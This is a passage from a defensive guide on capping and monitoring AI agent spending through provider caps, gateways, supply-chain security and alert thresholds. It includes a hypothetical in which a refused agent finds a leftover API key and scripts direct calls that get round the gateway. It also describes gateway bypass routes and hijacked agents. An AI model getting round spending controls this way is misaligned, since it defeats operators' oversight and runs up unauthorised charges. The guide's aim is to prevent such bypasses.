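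A provider can also change what its cap does. In *15th May 2024*, Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI limit that rejected requests once a project had spent its monthly allowance. Later, a customer on OpenAI's forum set a $1 limit on a test project and found that calls continued after a warning email (*Project limits not being respected*). Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, reports that OpenAI restored hard limits on 22 July 2026. The customer's $1 test is a cheap way to check what a cap does and is worth repeating periodically.

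Baker, who writes for a subscription-management software company, also points out that each provider can limit only what it bills, so a cap at Anthropic wouldn't cover the credit reports in the supplier task. The company running the agent therefore needs to track its own total across all services, with the providers' caps as a backup in case that total is wrong or a thief bypasses it.

### Prepaid balances and payments by agents

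A prepaid balance is a simple cap that doesn't depend on the customer's own software. New customers of the paid Gemini API must add at least $10 of credit, though Google may let those in the highest tier pay afterwards. If an experiment has $50 of credit and no other way to pay, an agent stuck in a loop or a thief can spend little more than that. Anthropic also sells credit in advance but offers automatic reloading, which has to stay off for the balance to work as a limit.

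The whole account still shares one balance, so one agent can use up everyone's credit. This limit suits a separate test account better than a service that customers depend on.

Agent payment protocols apply the same idea to single purchases. One of them, x402, takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". To buy a credit report this way, the host would request the report and receive a 402 reply with the price and payment details. After checking the price against the budget, it would send the request again with a signed payment from a digital wallet. The service would verify the payment and return the report. These payments usually use stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, such as one dollar.

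This lets the host see the exact price before it commits, and the agent doesn't need an account or a long-lived API key at every service. However, the seller sets the price, so a hostile service could charge $40 for a $4 report. A $50 budget alone would allow that, so the host also needs a maximum price for each kind of purchase. A stablecoin payment is also hard to reverse, whereas AWS agreed to reduce the DN42 operator's bill.

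AWS made its own version, AgentCore Payments, generally available on 18 August 2026, according to the fintech association NCFA (2026). It works with wallets from Coinbase or Stripe, and each payment session has a spending limit and an expiry time. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* separates this limit from the permission rules, which control the paid tools each agent may call. It recommends starting with a small budget and raising it as the agent proves reliable.

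The wallet should hold little more than the agents need for about a day. If someone steals its credentials or finds a way around the session limit, they can take no more than the balance.

### When a limit stops useful work

A limit that is too low wastes the money already spent, as when the 10-cent limit described earlier stopped ten-step workflows just before they finished.

Suppose a company starts 1,000 runs a month. Twenty legitimate runs need between $10 and $20 each, and two others get stuck in loops. With a $10 limit, the company wastes $200 on the 20 legitimate runs it stops and $20 on the two loops. With a $20 limit, the 20 runs finish and the loops cost $40. Raising the limit to $500 would not let any more legitimate runs finish and could increase the cost of the loops to $1,000. The best limit is therefore a little above the cost of the most expensive normal run, which the company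 can find only by recording what its runs cost.

Time limits involve the same choice. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under different settings. With 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, it solved 70 per cent, and 26 per cent of attempts ran out of time. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, it solved 86 per cent. The slower setting used more tokens, but a wrong or missing answer may cost the user more than the tokens do.

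Caps can also stop work by mistake. In *Tier 2 upgrade not propagating to API backend* (2026), a Gemini customer reported that Google had refused all calls for more than eight days, although the account had spent only about $250 of its $2,000 cap. The cap for the tier below is $250, so Google's systems may still have been applying the old limit. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), another customer reported 15 hours of refusals after spending ¥9,089 of a ¥20,000 cap. Both are the customers' own reports, but they are a reason to plan how an essential service would continue without its usual provider.

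The right response also depends on who a stop would affect. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt live services. A project for experiments can have a low hard limit, because a stopped experiment harms nobody. A service that customers use needs early alerts, a higher hard limit and strict limits on each run, so that a faulty run stops long before it can block other users. In both cases, a stop is much less disruptive if the host has saved the agent's work and a person can resume the run from the same point.

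## Building a gateway between the agent and the services

A gateway is a program that applies budgets, permission tables and guarded keys to every call. It runs outside the agent host, so neither a fault in the host nor an instruction on a hostile web page can change the rules.

### One call, from request to record

Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $8 of its $50 and requests another $4 credit report. The gateway handles the call in nine steps. For each step, the table lists one possible failure and the message the agent should receive if it occurs.

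| Step | What could go wrong | Message to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the caller by its virtual key | The key has expired | "This run no longer has access. Stop." The host also ends the run |
| 2. Check the permission and arguments | The agent wants to download an old report | "This agent may not download archived reports. Retrying will not help. Continue without them." |
| 3. Check the rate | The service accepts no more calls this minute | None if the wait is short, because the gateway holds the call. Otherwise: "No reports until 14:30. Work on something else." |
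| 4. Reserve the money | The run has only $2 left | "This report costs $4 and the run has $2 left. Finish with the reports you have." |
| 5. Add the real key | The vault has no key for this service | "The credit service has a setup fault. The gateway has alerted an operator. Do not retry." |
| 6. Forward the call | The connection fails after the order goes out | "The order may have gone through. Do not repeat it. The gateway is checking." |
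| 7. Inspect and trim the response | The report is 60 pages long | "These are pages 1 to 5 of 60. Ask for other pages by number." |
| 8. Settle the cost | The service charges $6, not $4 | "This report cost $6. The run has $36 left." |
| 9. Write the record | The log storage is full | None. The gateway refuses further paid calls until it can write again |

The gateway should also save a note before step 6. If it crashes while waiting for the credit service, the note shows that a $4 order may have gone out, and the gateway can use the order's idempotency key to ask the service whether it did. Without the note, the gateway might restart, release the reservation and let the agent buy the same report twice.

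The gateway should give a reason when it refuses a request. An agent that receives only "request failed" can't distinguish a forbidden action from a dropped connection, so it will probably try variations, and the company pays for the run's history again each time. The gateway should also count refusals and signal the host to end the run after, say, three for the same reason.

The gateway should write these messages itself instead of passing on the service's error text, which could contain hostile instructions. It also shouldn't trust what a tool server declares about its own tools. Zhang and colleagues point out that MCP's "read-only" label is only a hint, so a permission rule can't depend on it. MCP also recommends checking structured results against the tool's declared format, but a result can match that format and still contain 20,000 tokens of padding. Step 7 therefore needs a maximum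 result length for each tool.

### Where the checks can run

A company can put these checks in four places, and each misses some costs or actions.

| Place | What it can limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Library inside the agent host | Model calls, tool calls and the length of the history | Calls from programs the agent has written; spending by other hosts; everything, if an intruder takes over the host |
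| Gateway for model calls | Tokens, choice of model and model charges | Credit reports, rented machines and anything else that the model provider doesn't bill |
| Gateway for MCP tools | Which tools the agent uses and with what arguments | Model charges; calls that don't use MCP; purchases that a tool server makes on its own |
| Proxy for all outgoing traffic | Which addresses the agent's machine can reach and how much it sends | Prices and arguments inside encrypted connections; searches on the model provider's machines |

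In the supplier task, a gateway for model calls would have recorded 35 cents, and a gateway for MCP tools would have recorded $12. Both would have had to write to the same ledger to capture the whole cost.

An MCP gateway can also undercount purchases. If a tool called "check supplier" buys three reports every time the agent uses it, the gateway records one call and the company pays $12. To be counted, the tool server's own purchases have to go through a gateway too. Grouping calls by run is also harder because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the current MCP revision makes each request independent and leaves the host to assemble the conversation. A separate virtual key for each run identifies which calls belong together.

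An outgoing proxy covers the most traffic but usually provides the least detail about it. When a connection is encrypted, the proxy can normally read the destination's name but not the request, so it can't easily distinguish buying a report from looking up a company name. The company can configure the proxy to decrypt the traffic, but the proxy then has access to every password and document that passes through it, so it needs as much protection as the gateway.

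A company with several agents can reasonably use one gateway for model calls and another for tools, with a shared ledger and a network rule that blocks every other route. The host should still trim the history, because neither gateway can determine which old results the task needs. For a single agent with one paid tool, the library and a cap at the provider may be enough.

### Closing the other routes

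A gateway only works if the agent can't reach the service without it. Suppose the gateway has refused the agent's request for a thirteenth credit report, but an old settings file on the same machine still contains the real key. An agent that can run commands may find the file and write a short script that calls the credit service directly. This could happen without an attacker, since the script is a plausible way to finish the task. The service would bill for the new reports, but the gateway's ledger would stay at $48 because the calls didn't go through it.

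To close this route, the company needs both to keep real keys off the agent's machine and to block direct connections from it. If it only removes the keys, the agent can still use one that it finds in a chat message or that an attacker supplies, as Mandiant's testers did with their own GitHub token. Blocking connections alone doesn't stop the agent from leaking a key in a search query that the gateway forwards, and a thief could then use the key from another computer. Some services can also restrict a key to certain network addresses. If the credit service accepts the real key only from the gateway's address, a thief can't use a stolen copy from anywhere else.

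The network rule should allow connections to the gateway and refuse the rest. It should run outside the agent's machine, because an agent with administrator rights can change a firewall on its own machine. Several smaller routes also need attention:

- The agent's programs should not be able to reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which issues access tokens.
- Name lookups, which turn a web address into a network address, can carry data out in the names themselves. The company's own lookup server can refuse names that aren't on the list.
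- Coding agents need to download software packages. Mandiant advises routing these downloads through an internal repository and keeping raw API keys out of reach of programs on developers' machines.
- The company's network rules don't cover web tools that run at the model provider, so the gateway for model calls has to refuse requests that switch on a tool the agent may not use.

### When the gateway can't complete a check

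If the ledger is unreachable, the gateway can refuse calls (fail closed) or let them through (fail open). It should refuse any call that costs money or changes data. A free company-name lookup can go ahead, because the worst result is a busy service.

A compromise is to give each copy of the gateway a small emergency allowance. If five copies may each spend $20 while the ledger is down, work continues for a while and the company risks at most $100.

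Gateways differ in what they do when information is missing, and these defaults matter more than the feature lists. The three gateways mentioned earlier all keep the agent working but give up some control. LiteLLM skips the budget check if it has no database, Hadrian guesses the price of a tool call, and AEGIS lets a call through if it can't translate the tool's argument names. LiteLLM and Hadrian track spending, while AEGIS limits arguments, so a company might want more than one kind of check.

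The LiteLLM gateway has accidentally let calls through without tracking their cost, and has also accidentally blocked calls. In January 2026, according to LiteLLM, a badly formed entry in its price file made the software fall back silently on an old copy. For about 20 minutes, affected installations let calls to newer models through without tracking their cost. In February, a new Claude model was added to the price file but not to the list of models that customers' rules allowed, and the gateway rejected calls to it for about three hours. The February fault was more disruptive but easier to notice, because the calls failed.

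A company that chooses to fail closed can also have a worse outage than it intended. In April, some LiteLLM customers' databases briefly stopped responding. LiteLLM's reconnection code was supposed to keep the gateway running through such interruptions, but it froze the whole program, typically for 30 to 120 seconds. The program therefore didn't respond to routine health checks, and Kubernetes, the software supervising it, shut it down.

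### Keeping one count across several copies

A company that depends on a gateway will run several copies of it in case one fails. If each copy keeps its own totals, every limit is multiplied by the number of copies. Five copies would let a run with a $50 budget spend $250, and they would send 300 requests a minute to a service that accepts 60.

The copies can share a central ledger that checks and reserves in one step. This is exact, but every paid call then depends on the ledger. A faster method is for each copy to borrow part of the budget and spend it without asking again. The total never exceeds the budget, but money can get stuck. With k copies that each borrow an amount L, one copy may refuse a purchase while the others hold up to

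(k − 1) × L

With five copies and $5 loans, that is $20. Smaller loans leave less money stuck but require more trips to the ledger.

It is often simpler to send all of a run's calls to the same copy of the gateway. That copy can then keep the run's total and share only the daily and monthly totals. It must still save the run's total to the ledger in case it crashes.

A run may also need to stay with one provider account. OpenAI returns some of a model's reasoning in encrypted form, and only the organisation that made the request can use it in the next one. In February, follow-up calls through LiteLLM failed when its load balancing sent them to an account that couldn't decrypt the earlier reasoning.

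### Streams and long jobs

Models often stream their answers, sending the text in pieces as they generate it. The gateway can pass ordinary text straight to the user, but it should hold back a tool call until all of it has arrived, because it can't properly check an incomplete call.

Providers usually report the token count at the end of a stream. If the host disconnects early, the gateway may never get that count, and the provider may still charge for what the model wrote. The gateway should therefore cancel the request at the provider and, as with a call that times out, count the full reservation as spent until the bill shows otherwise.

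Jobs that take hours, such as a price comparison on rented machines, can't keep a connection open. The gateway should return a job number, keep the money reserved and check the job's status for the agent. If the agent checks instead, each check sends its history to the model again, and that input is billed every time. Starting from the hundredth call of the example run, checking once a minute for an hour costs about $64 in model input without caching.

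The job may also outlast the agent's one-hour virtual key. The gateway must be able to cancel the job and shut down its machines after the key expires, or the charges will continue with nobody able to stop them.

### Caching, delay and logs

A gateway can save money by storing answers. If two agents need the same credit report in one week, the second can get a stored copy and save $4, if the service's licence allows it. The gateway has to check the second agent's permission before it looks for the copy, or a trainee could receive a report that only the finance director may read. A false or malicious answer will also reach everyone who asks until the stored copy expires. Some caches reuse answers for similar questions, which is a bad idea for credit reports because two companies' registration numbers may differ by one digit.

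The gateway can also interfere with the provider's prompt caching. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM moved certain instructions to a different part of the prompt when sending Claude Code sessions to Amazon Bedrock, so the prompts no longer matched the cached ones. Among customers who reported the fault, the share of input read from the cache fell from about 90 per cent to between 25 and 45 per cent, and daily spending doubled or tripled. Every request still returned a correct answer, so customers could detect the fault only from the cache figures and the bill.

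The delay a gateway adds is rarely a good reason to do without one. If its checks take 20 milliseconds per call, a 500-call run takes ten seconds longer. Asking the provider for an exact token count before each call took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds in Khan's tests. That would add 7 to 14 minutes to the same run, so exact counts make sense only when the budget is tight.

The log should let an investigator reconstruct who spent what and which rule allowed it. For each call, it should record the time, run, agent, user, service, action, decision, reserved amount and actual charge, plus the arguments that set the price. It doesn't need the full prompt or report. To detect repeated calls without storing their contents, the gateway can keep a keyed fingerprint, a short code that it computes from the arguments and a secret. An ordinary fingerprint, computed without the secret, is less safe for something like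 a registration number, because an intruder could compute the code for every possible number and compare the results with the log.

Secrets get into logs when software records everything and then tries to remove the sensitive parts. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that some customers' custom safety checks could return the entire request, including API keys in plain text, and that the gateway then copied the request into spending logs and monitoring systems. It is safer for a gateway to log only the fields on an approved list.

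Removing secrets afterwards can also cause trouble. In August, a LiteLLM developer made a one-line change that masked credentials in the gateway's records of failed calls. The masking code copied each record in a way that roughly doubled its size with every retry, enough to turn one kilobyte into a gigabyte after twenty retries. In September, one customer's model provider kept failing while the gateway's shared store was also unreachable. One gateway process grew to 61 gigabytes, the operating system killed dozens of processes, and users received thousands of errors.

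### All the keys in one place

The main objection to a gateway is that it gathers a company's keys where one break-in can expose them all. Suppose ten agent hosts hold one key each, and each host has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in each year. On average, the company loses 0.1 keys a year. If it moves all ten keys to a gateway with the same 1 per cent chance, the average loss is unchanged, but a single break-in exposes all ten.

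The comparison changes if every host holds all ten keys, as happens when developers copy the same settings file. The chance of a break-in on at least one host is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, and a single break-in exposes all ten keys. A gateway is also easier to defend than an agent host because it doesn't need to open web pages or run programs that a model has written, but attackers have more reason to target it.

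An intruder in the gateway can steal keys and also change what the company's agents do. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes flaws that let a user with few rights become an administrator and run programs on the gateway's machine. Someone who controls the gateway can change a model's replies directly, without tricking the model with a hidden instruction, and can therefore write the tool calls that the agents carry out.

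The objection became concrete in 2026, when attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM is often used as a gateway, and many agent programs also include it as a library for calling models.

### March: a stolen password and a security scanner

The first attack began with Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. A criminal group called TeamPCP stole an access token through a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project. According to Akamai, the group used the token about three weeks later, on 19 March, to alter 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub Action, a component that other projects run automatically. Projects that loaded the Action by an altered label then received the attackers' code.

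LiteLLM ran Trivy in the automated system that tests and publishes its software. *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's written account (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives three causes of the incident: the system didn't specify a fixed version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and the permanent credentials for publishing releases were in that environment's variables, where the altered scanner could read them.

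On 24 March, the attackers used the credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python programs download their components. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and environment variables, and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own.

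LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM's normal rate is about 1,700. PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of installations fetched whatever version was newest.

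The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims, because one company's automated tests may download a package hundreds of times a day. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations (SC Media, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, 2026). CloudSEK said this figure is a reconstruction of how many were exposed and still needs independent verification, so the number of companies that lost keys could be much lower.

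LiteLLM was one target in a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to JavaScript packages, then to the code scanner Checkmarx KICS, LiteLLM and, on 27 March, Telnyx. Credentials stolen in one attack could be used in another. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports Mandiant's count of more than 1,000 affected online software environments and names Mercor AI as the first confirmed victim to come forward.

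The best-documented victim is the European Commission, which had received the altered Trivy through normal updates. The EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU (2026), found that an attacker obtained a Commission AWS key on 19 March and used it to create another key for an existing user. Alerts came five days later. The attacker took data from websites hosted for up to 71 EU bodies and departments, and an extortion group later published about 340 gigabytes of it. A spending limit would not have prevented the theft, because the attacker wanted the data.

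Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that TeamPCP made money from stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. It also warns that someone with access to a company's AI systems could use its models and tools to find and collect sensitive files.

### October: a key that nobody cancelled

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its release system, started replacing permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones, and signed its container images, the ready-to-run packages that many customers use. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains how attackers still got past these measures.

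On 27 May, a LiteLLM configuration file containing the master key to the company's internal platform for running coding agents was added to a public code repository. LiteLLM quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The agents needed permission to propose code changes, but LiteLLM had given them direct access through a GitHub token with far broader permissions than this task required. The token belonged to the owner of the company's entire GitHub organisation.

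The attacker used the owner's token to obtain two engineers' tokens and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to language models. The attacker then tried to point the release system at a malicious copy of the code. When the change wasn't approved, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. A release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the device rule anyway.

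LiteLLM's own system therefore built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October. PyPI froze it after about 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the container images stayed up for nearly an hour longer.

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes code that ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. According to Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised*, the code also stole the provider keys stored in the gateway, which supports the objection.

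Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to learn which AI models the credentials could reach, the usual first step in LLMjacking. Victims had less than three hours after the package's removal to replace their keys before those tests. When Martin wrote, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the October release. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, but Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

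### What would have helped

| Precaution by a LiteLLM user | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Install only a fixed version with a known checksum | Yes, unless the user updated that day | Yes, unless the user updated that day |
| Wait three days before installing any new release | Yes | Yes |
| Use the official container image | Yes, because its components had fixed versions | No, the attacker published images too |
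| Check the signature | LiteLLM did not sign its images yet | No, LiteLLM's own system had signed the release |
| Let the gateway connect only to the services it needs | Probably | Probably |

The last precaution protects the gateway's machine but not a developer's laptop that has the same package installed. It is also weaker if the list includes GitHub, because TeamPCP's tools could send stolen data through GitHub repositories, according to CERT-EU. LiteLLM has since moved to signatures that don't depend on a stored key, so there is no longer a signing key to steal. An attacker who controls the release system could probably still get a malicious version signed.

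Waiting three days takes the least effort of these measures, but it delays security fixes. In April, attackers began exploiting a database flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media. A user who waited three days for the fix would have been exposed for at least another 36 hours. PyPI recommends exempting security fixes from the wait, and some update tools do this automatically. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can turn a published fix into an attack before users have upgraded. It now offers early access to fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry. Users without this access should be ready to take the gateway off the network while they check and install a fix.

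Agents make some gateway flaws easier to exploit because every agent has a valid key for the gateway. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) disclosed several flaws after an outside audit and reports from independent researchers. The two rated "high" required such a key, so a hijacked agent could have met the requirement. The gateway's administration pages should therefore be on a network that agents can't reach.

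A company should also plan for an intruder who gets in despite all this. Each real key in the gateway should permit only what the agents need and have a cap set at the provider, which still applies if someone steals the key. Payments and web searches can go through separate gateways, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the other's keys.

These attacks don't show that companies would be safer without a gateway. The malicious code took keys from any machine that installed the package, including agent hosts that used LiteLLM only as a library, and the March attack did not affect the official gateway image. The October attack is stronger evidence against using a gateway, because it reached the images and the stored keys. In both attacks, the loss depended on how many valuable keys the infected machine held. That is a reason to put few keys in each gateway and, as an expert quoted by SC Media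 suggests, to treat the gateway like a system built to store secrets.

The gateway is also a single point of failure, as LiteLLM's outages show. Running several copies protects against a broken machine but not against a faulty version installed on all of them, so operators should upgrade one copy first. For work that can't wait, they can keep an emergency key with a low cap, stored where no agent can reach it.

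### When a capped key is enough

A gateway takes time to set up, update and secure, and sometimes too little is at risk to justify that work. Suppose one agent uses one search service with $50 of prepaid credit, automatic top-ups are off, and the key can only be used for searches. If a gateway took an engineer two days to install and half a day a month to maintain, it would cost far more than the $50 it could save.

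This works only if the key has a single harmless purpose, the provider stops calls promptly at the cap, and nobody else depends on the balance. An agent with the search key could still send out confidential text in its queries, so it shouldn't have access to any such text. The credit service's key is unsuitable even with a $50 cap, because it also allows free downloads of every old report. A key that can pay invoices is unsuitable too, since a cap doesn't control who receives the money.

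A company has more reason to build a gateway as it adds agents. Three agents with separate keys capped at $50 each can lose up to $150, and the provider's records show which agent spent it. With thirty agents and five services, the company would have up to 150 keys to issue, cap and cancel. LiteLLM's October attack began with a forgotten key.

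## Testing the controls, watching for overspending and responding to it

A spending limit can be configured and still fail. LiteLLM's gateway, for example, stopped tracking the cost of some calls because of one malformed entry in its price file. The cheapest way to find such faults is to cause them deliberately before the agent gets a real key.

### A test plan that costs nothing

The tests need a mock service that accepts the same requests as the real one, returns whatever fault the tester chooses and records a simulated charge for each paid request. They also need a mock model, which can be a script that always asks for another call. A real model might give up after a few failures, so the tester wouldn't discover that a limit was missing. The script costs nothing to run, but the host should still record what a real model's input would have cost.

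Suppose the supplier agent may spend $50 a run and $200 a day on reports at $4 each. The host sets a task aside after three failures, allows six model calls for reading a catalogue and cuts each page to 2,500 tokens. Only the gateway retries, with at most four attempts per call. These results would count as a pass:

| What the tester arranges | Calls | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Every order fails with a permanent error, worded differently each time | 3 orders, then the host sets the task aside | $0 |
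| Every catalogue page links to another | 6 model calls and 5 pages | At most 54 cents of model input |
| The service answers 429 twice, each time with a 30-second wait, then accepts | 3 requests over at least 60 seconds, with no model calls in between | $4 |
| The service accepts an order, then drops the connection | 2 requests with the same idempotency key, 1 order | $4 |
| Twenty runs each order a report at once, with $10 left for the day | 2 orders and 18 refusals | $8 |
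| The tester cancels a run's virtual key after its third report | 3 orders and no more | $12 |
| The gateway is switched off | No requests | $0 |

The tester should count calls in the imitation service's records, because the gateway's ledger won't include any call that bypassed it. For the last test, it helps to leave a copy of the imitation service's key in an old settings file and have the script try it. If an order reaches the imitation service, the network rules have a gap.

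Some of the tests need a second version. A 429 for a spending cap should lead to no retries and a message to a person. The dropped-connection test should also be run with an order that takes effect 90 seconds late, since Li's agents often paid twice in that case. A gateway that remembers valid keys for a minute would fail the cancelled-key test because it would keep accepting the key after cancellation. At one order every two seconds, the run could buy nine more reports before its $50 budget stopped it.

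The simultaneous orders need to be repeated many times, across every copy of the gateway, because the fault depends on timing. If two checks collide in 5 per cent of trials, a single trial has a 95 per cent chance of missing the fault, while a hundred trials have only a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰).

Limits that are far too tight could still pass all seven tests, so the tester should also replay a few dozen ordinary tasks and check that they all finish. The whole set is worth repeating after each upgrade of the host or gateway. But an imitation of the service contains only the faults its developer thought of, so the agent should use a small prepaid balance for its first weeks with the real service.

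### What to watch once the agent is live

The supplier task gives a normal value for each of the main warning signs.

| Signal | Supplier task | What an unusual value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per completed task | 7 | A loop, or a tool that keeps asking for more calls |
| Repeats of an identical paid call | 0 | A lost result, or a retry without an idempotency key |
| Largest growth in input from one model call to the next | 7,700 tokens | Padded tool results |
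| Refusals by the gateway | 0 | A hijacked agent, or a rule that is too strict |
| Spending per run | $12.35 | Poor choices, even if every call succeeds |
| Models, regions or network addresses never used before | None | A stolen key |

The number of calls per completed task is a useful measure because it can rise even when every call succeeds. But the ratio is undefined for a run that completes nothing, such as the one in which the accounting agent made 15,000 calls on one broken record, so the monitor must also count calls since the last completed task.

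Unfamiliar use, such as calls to a model the company has never used, is the easiest warning sign to interpret. In *Gemini API Billing Spike ($213)*, a customer describes a small app that wrote titles with one text model. The bill included an image model and a larger text model that appeared nowhere in the app's code, and traffic had peaked at eight requests a second, far more than the app's users could have produced. Because the normal number of calls to an unused model is zero, a company can set an alert for any such call without first collecting months of statistics.

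The gateway can't detect a thief who calls the provider directly, but comparing its ledger with the provider's usage figures every day can reveal the extra calls. If the provider counts 10,000 calls and the gateway forwarded 9,000, something else is using the key.

### Why alerts on actions come sooner

When an agent orders a large machine, the cloud provider immediately knows who ordered what and when, so it can log the event within minutes. The charge takes longer to appear because the provider has to measure how long the machine runs, gather usage records from many systems and apply the customer's prices and discounts.

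InfoQ recommends setting up alerts on three AWS events before an agent receives its first credential: RunInstances (which starts machines), CreateStack (which builds everything in a template) and InvokeModel (which calls a language model). In the DN42 incident, an alert on CreateStack could have exposed the duplicate stacks while the agent was still making them. An alert on every model call would be useless to a company that makes thousands a day, so its InvokeModel alert should cover only models the company's programs don't use.

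A theft from a family tyre shop in Brazil resulted in a bill of about $14,000. According to a relative's post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, Google's automatic warning of suspicious activity came two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear. Even the warning came too late, so an action that the agent never has a reason to take should trigger an automatic stop as well as a message.

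Providers are shortening the delay in detecting overspending on AI services. Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* describes a system that compares a customer's spending with its past pattern and, for Gemini, uses near-real-time estimates instead of waiting for the final bill. Such alerts work better on one service than on the whole account. If a company spends $10,000 a day on cloud services, including $20 on models, increasing model spending to $500 would make it 25 times the normal amount but add less than 5 per cent to the total.

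### Setting a threshold from a baseline

Suppose the supplier agent did 600 harmless runs last month, 30 on each of 20 working days. Most cost about $12, but a few large jobs cost much more. The company wants an alert when a run's spending is unusual, and checking each alert takes ten minutes.

| Alert when a run passes | Harmless runs above it | Time spent checking them |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 60 | 10 hours |
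| $24 | 12 | 2 hours |
| $32 | 3 | 30 minutes |

If one run a month is really stuck in a loop, the $16 threshold produces 61 alerts that month, while the $32 threshold produces four. Someone checking 61 alerts will probably have stopped paying attention by the time they reach the real one. The lower threshold would save at most $16 by catching the loop sooner, which doesn't justify nine and a half hours of extra work.

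Even a good alert on one run saves little here, because the budget stops the run at $50 anyway. It matters more when something affects many runs, such as a hostile web page that keeps appearing in search results. The company could list single alerts in a daily report and interrupt someone only when two runs pass $32 on the same day. Three harmless runs in 600 is a rate of 0.5 per cent, so the chance of two or more in a day of 30 runs is

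1 − 0.995³⁰ − 30 × 0.005 × 0.995²⁹ ≈ 0.01

That is about one false alarm every 100 working days, or five months. The calculation assumes that expensive runs are unrelated. If the purchasing department does its large jobs at the end of each quarter, false alarms will cluster then. The company should compare those weeks with earlier quarter-ends.

False alarms also add up across alerts. If each of ten agents had six alerts, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per day, there would be at least one false alarm on about 45 per cent of days (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). A company with many agents therefore needs a stricter threshold for each alert.

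A baseline that updates itself can miss a gradual rise in spending. If spending grows by 10 per cent a week, it never passes a threshold set 50 per cent above the previous week's total, yet it more than doubles in eight weeks. A fixed monthly ceiling that only a person can raise would catch this.

### What to do when spending gets out of control

The order below suits an agent that is overspending on the company's own systems.

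1. **Stop the run and its sub-agents.** The host also has to stop whatever starts new runs, such as incoming email, or the agent may be back within minutes.
2. **Revoke the credential.** Cancelling a virtual key that belongs to one run affects nothing else. Cancelling a shared key can break other services that depend on it, as Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, points out, so the owner should list those services in advance.
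3. **Delete resources that are still charging.** This needs a separate emergency credential that no agent can reach, since the agent's own no longer works.
4. **Preserve the records.** These include the gateway's ledger, the cloud activity log, the agent's conversation history and the provider's usage data, with a note of when somebody took each step.
5. **Find the cause.** Replaying the run against the imitation service shows whether the fix works before the agent gets a new key.
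6. **Contact the provider.** A request for a refund is stronger with the cause and the records attached.

If a thief is using the key, the owner should revoke it first, because stopping the agent won't stop the thief. The owner should open a support case immediately and add the details later. If deleting a machine would destroy evidence, the owner can copy its disk first. With fifty identical machines costing $100 an hour, copying one machine's disk and deleting the rest is a reasonable compromise.

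Stopping the agent does not shut down the machines it has already rented. If someone stops it at 6 p.m. and deletes the fifty machines at 9 a.m. the next day, the company owes another $1,500. Programs the agent wrote may also still be running with their own keys. Some templates replace any machine that is deleted, so it is safer to delete the whole stack than to delete machines one by one.

The bill may keep rising for a day after all usage has stopped, because older charges are still arriving. The dates of use show whether a charge is new, but sometimes its source is still unclear. AWSInsider's *AWS Step-by-Step* (2026) describes continuing charges for a service that appeared to be empty. AWS's own cost-analysis agent couldn't explain them. A second AWS assistant suggested a billing error or continuing charges for deleted resources, and advised checking the cost data and activity logs before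 contacting support.

Runaway spending can also resume when a provider's cap is raised or resets. Raising the limit on an AWS project that has reached its spend limit reactivates the project, so an owner who only wants to look around may set the same loop running again. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, a blocked service returns to normal when the next budget period begins. A loop that hits a monthly cap on the 28th could start spending again on the 1st if nobody has fixed it.

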